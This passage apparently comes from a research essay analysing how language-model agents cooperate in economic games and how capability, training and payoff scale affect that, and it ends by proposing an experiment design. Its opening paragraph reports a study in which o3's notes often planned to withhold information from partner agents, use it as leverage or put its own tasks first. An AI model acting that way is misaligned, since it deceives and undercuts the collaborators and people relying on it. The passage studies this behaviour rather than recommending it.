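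The notes that agents wrote before acting support the same conclusion. Yadav and colleagues found explicit plans to withhold information, use it as leverage or put the agent's own tasks first in 39.3 per cent of o3's notes, compared with 0.1 per cent of o3-mini's. These notes may be rationalisations rather than causes of the agents' choices, but the case for deliberate withholding is much stronger for o3 than for o3-mini.

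Small incentives raised the output of models that had been withholding information. When each piece of information truthfully shared earned the sender $1,000, o3's output nearly tripled, from 34 to 100 tasks, and GPT-5 Mini's rose by 75 per cent. The output of Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which already shared freely, changed by less than 5 per cent. Explicit instructions to request what they needed, send what others requested and submit at once doubled GPT-5 Mini's output and raised o3's by 83 per cent, so vague instructions may have contributed to these two models' low output.

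The experiment tests whether agents follow an instruction. It doesn't test the theorem about capability, because without the bonus, sharing doesn't affect the sender's own revenue, however capable the sender is. A selfish player is therefore indifferent, and any choice it makes is consistent with Topkis's theorem. A player that had adopted the group's goal would always share.

With the bonus, sharing raises both an agent's own revenue and the group's, so the experiment comes closer to testing best replies. o3 still reached only 49 per cent of perfect play. Unless it expected to gain more by bargaining, it wasn't fully maximising either its own revenue or the group's.

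### Goals across model versions

A comparison of two released models varies more than capability. Between releases, a developer may change the training data, the behaviour that training rewards and the default instructions. Any of these can change how much cooperation is worth to a model, which in the theory is a change to the payoff formula.

Affonso's *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, the source of the falling GPT figures at the start, shows that the direction of changes in cooperation has little to do with capability. It covers 25 models from seven developers playing 38 games, most of them for ten rounds. Cooperation among OpenAI's smaller models fell to as low as 1.5 per cent, with GPT-5 Nano. Among Google's Flash models it rose from 8.3 per cent with Gemini 2.0 Flash to 28.5 per cent with Gemini 2.5 Flash and 56.8 per cent with Gemini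 3 Flash. These models all faced the same opponents in the same games. The 25 models differed little in how well they coordinated or how many steps ahead they reasoned.

Affonso also suggests that cooperation grows with capability within a single generation. The four larger Claude models cooperated between 69 and 71.5 per cent of the time, and the two smaller Haiku models about 40 per cent. But the larger models played only against fixed strategies, such as tit-for-tat, which copies its opponent's last move, and only once in each combination of game and opponent. The Haiku models also played against other language models. This difference in opponents may explain much of the gap, because a model's average can depend heavily on whom it plays. Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, cooperated 92.8 per cent of the time after its opponent had cooperated and 4.5 per cent after its opponent had defected.

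Changes in training can alter cooperation even when a model's size and design stay the same. In *Coopshift*, Liu, Du and colleagues (2026) compared three versions of each of seven small open models: the base model, a version trained on example answers, and a version further trained on preferences or rewards.

Copies of each version played one another for 200 rounds. In a public-goods game, the base models contributed in 57 to 60 per cent of their choices, depending on the payoffs. The range fell to 34 to 43 per cent after training on example answers, and to 31 to 42 per cent after the further training. These figures are averages over the seven models when they could see 40 past rounds. The training may have changed more than the models' goals, because it also makes a model better at following the rules of a game.

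### One number for capability

A general capability score adds up skills that can have opposite effects on cooperation. In language models, an ability such as reasoning can also affect both what an agent achieves and how it chooses. In the theorem, however, capability changes the payoffs, and the player chooses well at every level. If a weaker model cooperates only because it fails to work out that defecting has a higher payoff, better reasoning can end its cooperation without any change in the payoffs.

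*Corrupted by Reasoning* (Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues, 2025) reports results that fit this possibility. Seven copies of a model played a public-goods game for 15 rounds. In each round, each agent first chose between a group whose members could reward or punish one another and a group without sanctions. It then decided how many of its 20 tokens for the round to contribute. The experimenters multiplied the contributions by 1.6 and divided the result equally. The prompts did not tell agents what to aim for.

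The models came from 2024 and early 2025, and the experiments ran from January to March 2025. Free-riding here means contributing 5 tokens or fewer:

| Model | Average contribution | Free-riding |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 18.7 | 0% |
| GPT-4o Mini | 14.9 | 0% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 14.3 | 0% |
| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 0% |
| o3-mini, high reasoning effort | 12.6 | 30% |
| o3-mini, medium effort | 11.1 | 0% |
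| o3-mini, low effort | 9.3 | 7% |
| o1-preview | 9.2 | 51% |
| o1-mini | 5.4 | 69% |

The top four models aren't reasoning models, and all four contributed more than any reasoning model. With all seven agents in one group, each contributed token returns only 1.6/7, or about 0.23, of a token to its contributor. An agent that expects no sanctions therefore earns the most by contributing nothing, as o1-mini often did. Llama's larger contributions are further from this best reply.

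Sanctions can make free-riding unprofitable. An agent saves about 15.4 tokens by contributing nothing instead of everything, but it loses 3 tokens for each punishment token that others spend on it, so six punishment tokens would more than cancel the gain. The best reply depends on what an agent expects the others to do, so a low contribution doesn't by itself show good or bad reasoning.

The three rows for o3-mini come closest to varying one ability within one model. The average contribution rose with reasoning effort, which is the opposite of the pattern across models. But the result for high effort comes from a single run, in which about two-thirds of contributions were at least 15 tokens and nearly a third were 5 or fewer, so more runs could easily change the average. Every agent in a group also had the same effort setting, so each agent's partners changed along with it.

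### Replies to payoffs

Ferraz, Houf and Ferrea (2026), in *The internal anatomy of strategic choice in large language models*, tested how well models respond to payoffs in all 144 games in which two players each have two actions and rank the four outcomes without ties. Four open models from 2024 and 2025 played each game once and chose the action recommended by standard game theory 71 to 89 per cent of the time.

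The three models that don't reason before answering chose roughly as if they were best-responding to an opponent who picks at random. GPT-OSS, a reasoning model, behaved more like a player who expects the opponent to think that way and best-responds to that. Ferraz and colleagues caution that this describes the model's choices, not how it reaches them.

This matters more for the equilibrium theorem than for the one-player theorem. Suppose both players in the joint project expect an average cooperation level of 0.5 from each other, whatever the other's capability. With θ_1 = θ_2 = 1, each chooses 0.45. If θ_1 rises to 1.5, player 1 moves to 0.675, as the one-player theorem predicts, but player 2 stays at 0.45. Neither player responds to the other's choice unless they meet again and learn from what they observe.

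Ferraz and colleagues also examined the internal activity of a base version of Qwen2.5 and its instruction-trained version, which made almost the same choices. In both, they could identify from this activity which action the payoffs favoured. But the strength of that signal helped predict the choice, after accounting for the payoffs themselves, only in the trained version. Two models that choose alike in one set of games may therefore respond differently when the payoffs change.

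A known final round also tests whether agents play best replies. In Affonso's prisoner's dilemma, a player gets 3 points if both cooperate, 5 for defecting against a cooperator, 1 if both defect and 0 for cooperating alone. Against tit-for-tat, the best reply over ten rounds is to cooperate nine times and then defect, which earns 32 points instead of the 30 from always cooperating. On average, Gemini 3 Pro's play resembled this, with cooperation above 54 per cent up to the ninth round and none in the tenth. Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated 56.9 per cent of the time in the tenth round.

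Opus may have failed to plan for the end of the game, or it may value cooperation in a way that the points don't capture. In the second case, it could be playing a best reply given its own payoffs, which differ from those in the prompt. The theorem would still apply to it, but an experimenter who took the points to be its payoffs would make wrong predictions.

Models also differ from people in how they respond to experience. In the standard public-goods game, contributing nothing is the only equilibrium, and adaptive players should move towards it over time. Human contributions usually do decline. *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (2026) reports that, of the eleven models with complete results, seven ended the game contributing more than at the start, three contributed the same and one contributed less. The results on learning in supermodular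 games may therefore describe these agents poorly. The models also differed from people in the prisoner's dilemma, where none of the twelve in the study cooperated at a rate within the human range of 20 to 50 per cent.

Reasoning models may fit the theory more closely in one respect. *Reputation, Strategy, and Emotion Effects on Generative AI Cooperation* (2026) finds that they respond more to the partner's strategy than earlier models without reasoning did, and that displays of emotion no longer have an overall effect on their choices.

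*Coopshift* measures the response to payoffs most directly, because it varies the return to cooperation for a fixed model. In the public-goods game, when the return on each unit contributed fell from 0.8 to 0.4, cooperation declined by about 3 percentage points in the base models and about 10 in both trained versions. Liu and colleagues also used an assurance game, which resembles the stag hunt. In this game, a joint project pays more than a safe option, but only if enough players join. When the extra reward fell from 40 to 5 per cent, base models kept joining about 87 per cent of the time, while the most heavily trained versions went from 85 to 76 per cent. Training thus made the models respond more to payoffs in the direction the theory predicts, though the responses were modest.

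### The same game in different units

Multiplying every payoff in a game by ten leaves every best reply unchanged. *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages* (Han, Huynh and colleagues, 2026) uses this to test LLM agents in a case where the predicted effect of scaling is zero.

Han and colleagues had two copies of a model play a prisoner's dilemma for ten rounds. Each got a penalty of 2 if both cooperated and 6 if both defected. If only one defected, it got 0 and the other got 10. The researchers multiplied the penalties by ten factors, from 0.01 to 1,000. They also varied the language of the prompt (English, French, Vietnamese, Chinese or Arabic) and told each agent either that it was cooperative or that it was selfish. 10,000 pairs played the game. The models are newer than those in the public-goods study, though several are small versions.

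| Model | Lowest cooperation rate at any scale | Highest |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 37% | 45% |
| Qwen3 235B-A22B | 40% | 49% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68% | 87% |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 44% | 68% |
| Grok 4.20 | 27% | 91% |

Every model's cooperation varied across penalty sizes by more than chance would explain. Grok mostly defected when the penalties were tiny and mostly cooperated when they were of ordinary size. GPT-5.4 Nano also became more cooperative as the penalties grew, while Qwen3 became slightly less so. Because the models moved in different directions, the five-model average varied by only 15 percentage points and described none of them well. Most of the large changes occurred among the smallest penalties.

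The prediction of no effect assumes that the agent's payoff consists only of the stated penalties. Suppose instead that the agent also places a fixed value of 3 on cooperating. In a single round against a cooperator, defecting reduces its penalty by 2 at the original scale, so it cooperates. If all penalties are ten times as large, defecting reduces its penalty by 20, so it defects. A fixed value on cooperation could explain why a model cooperates less as the penalties grow, but Grok and GPT-5.4 Nano cooperated more. Han and colleagues suggest other possible causes, including the way models process small decimals, but their experiment can't show which is responsible.

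The labels "cooperative" and "selfish" didn't reliably change behaviour in the intended direction either. When no penalty exceeded 1, all five models cooperated more if told they were selfish. At larger scales, Claude and Gemini cooperated more when told they were cooperative, but Qwen3 still cooperated 68 percentage points less. This may be because the prompt described a criminal interrogation, where a cooperative suspect might be one who confesses. Writing a goal into a prompt doesn't guarantee that the agent has that goal.

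The effect of scale also varied with language, by a factor of about two within each model. But the Chinese and Arabic prompts stated the payoffs as penalties and then told agents to maximise their reward, so the differences between languages may partly reflect this inconsistency.

These results make it harder to interpret any experiment that represents greater capability by larger numbers in a prompt. If an agent cooperates more when its return on joint work rises from 0.5 to 5, it may be responding to the better return or to the change from a decimal to a whole number.

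### An experiment that varies one capability

A direct test of the theorem would keep the agent and its objective fixed, change one capability, and measure how that affects the return to cooperation before looking at what the agent chooses. None of the experiments above does all of this.

Suppose an agent divides ten units of work between a joint project and its own project, and is always instructed to earn as many points as possible. The capability being varied is a tool, such as a code library, that the agent can use while working but not while deciding how to divide the work. The tool can then change what the work earns without changing how well the agent reasons about the decision. Varying reasoning effort instead, as with o3-mini, could change both.

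The experimenters first assign the division of work themselves and record how many points each project yields, with and without the tool. A scripted partner contributes the same amount every time. The agent then chooses its own division, while the experimenters vary a bonus for each unit of joint work until they find the bonus at which it switches to the joint project. (A negative bonus is a charge.) An agent that maximises its points should switch when the bonus equals the difference between the two returns. With invented figures for two different tools:

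| | Points per unit of joint work | Points per unit of own work | Bonus at which the agent should switch |
|---|---|---|---|
| No tool | 4 | 5 | 1 |
| Tool A | 7 | 6 | −1 |
| Tool B | 6 | 9 | 3 |

Both tools make the agent better at joint work and at its own work, so either would probably raise a general capability score. But tool A adds more to joint work and should lower the required bonus by 2, while tool B adds more to the agent's own work and should raise it by 2. Testing both can show whether the agent simply cooperates more whenever it has a tool.

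This method also works if the agent has goals that the experimenters don't know about, provided they know that the tool doesn't change those goals. An agent that values cooperation for its own sake, at 2 points per unit, would switch at a bonus of −1 without either tool, −3 with tool A and 1 with tool B. Each figure is 2 lower than in the table, but tool A still lowers the required bonus by 2 and tool B still raises it by 2. The value the agent places on cooperation cancels when the bonuses are compared, just as any term that doesn't depend on capability cancels in Topkis's theorem.

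If the choices don't match the predictions, the agent may have misjudged what the tool does for it. To check this, the experimenters could tell some agents the measured returns and leave others to estimate them. If only the informed agents behave as predicted, the mismatch comes from agents misjudging their own abilities, not from how they respond to payoffs.

Other agents could receive a useless tool with an equally long description, to show whether the extra text alone affects their choices. Multiplying all points by ten should multiply the predicted changes in the bonus by ten, so this test would reveal the kind of sensitivity to units that Han and colleagues found. The number of past rounds an agent can see must stay the same, because longer records often reduced cooperation in Liu and colleagues' memory experiments.

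A test of the equilibrium theorem needs a second live agent in place of the scripted partner. The experimenters would first have to measure the return to joint work at several levels of the partner's contribution, to check that it rises as the partner contributes more. The agents would then play until their choices settled, and one of them would receive a tool. With tool A, neither agent should end up contributing less than before, provided the partner has enough rounds to notice and respond. With tool B, both agents could end up contributing less.
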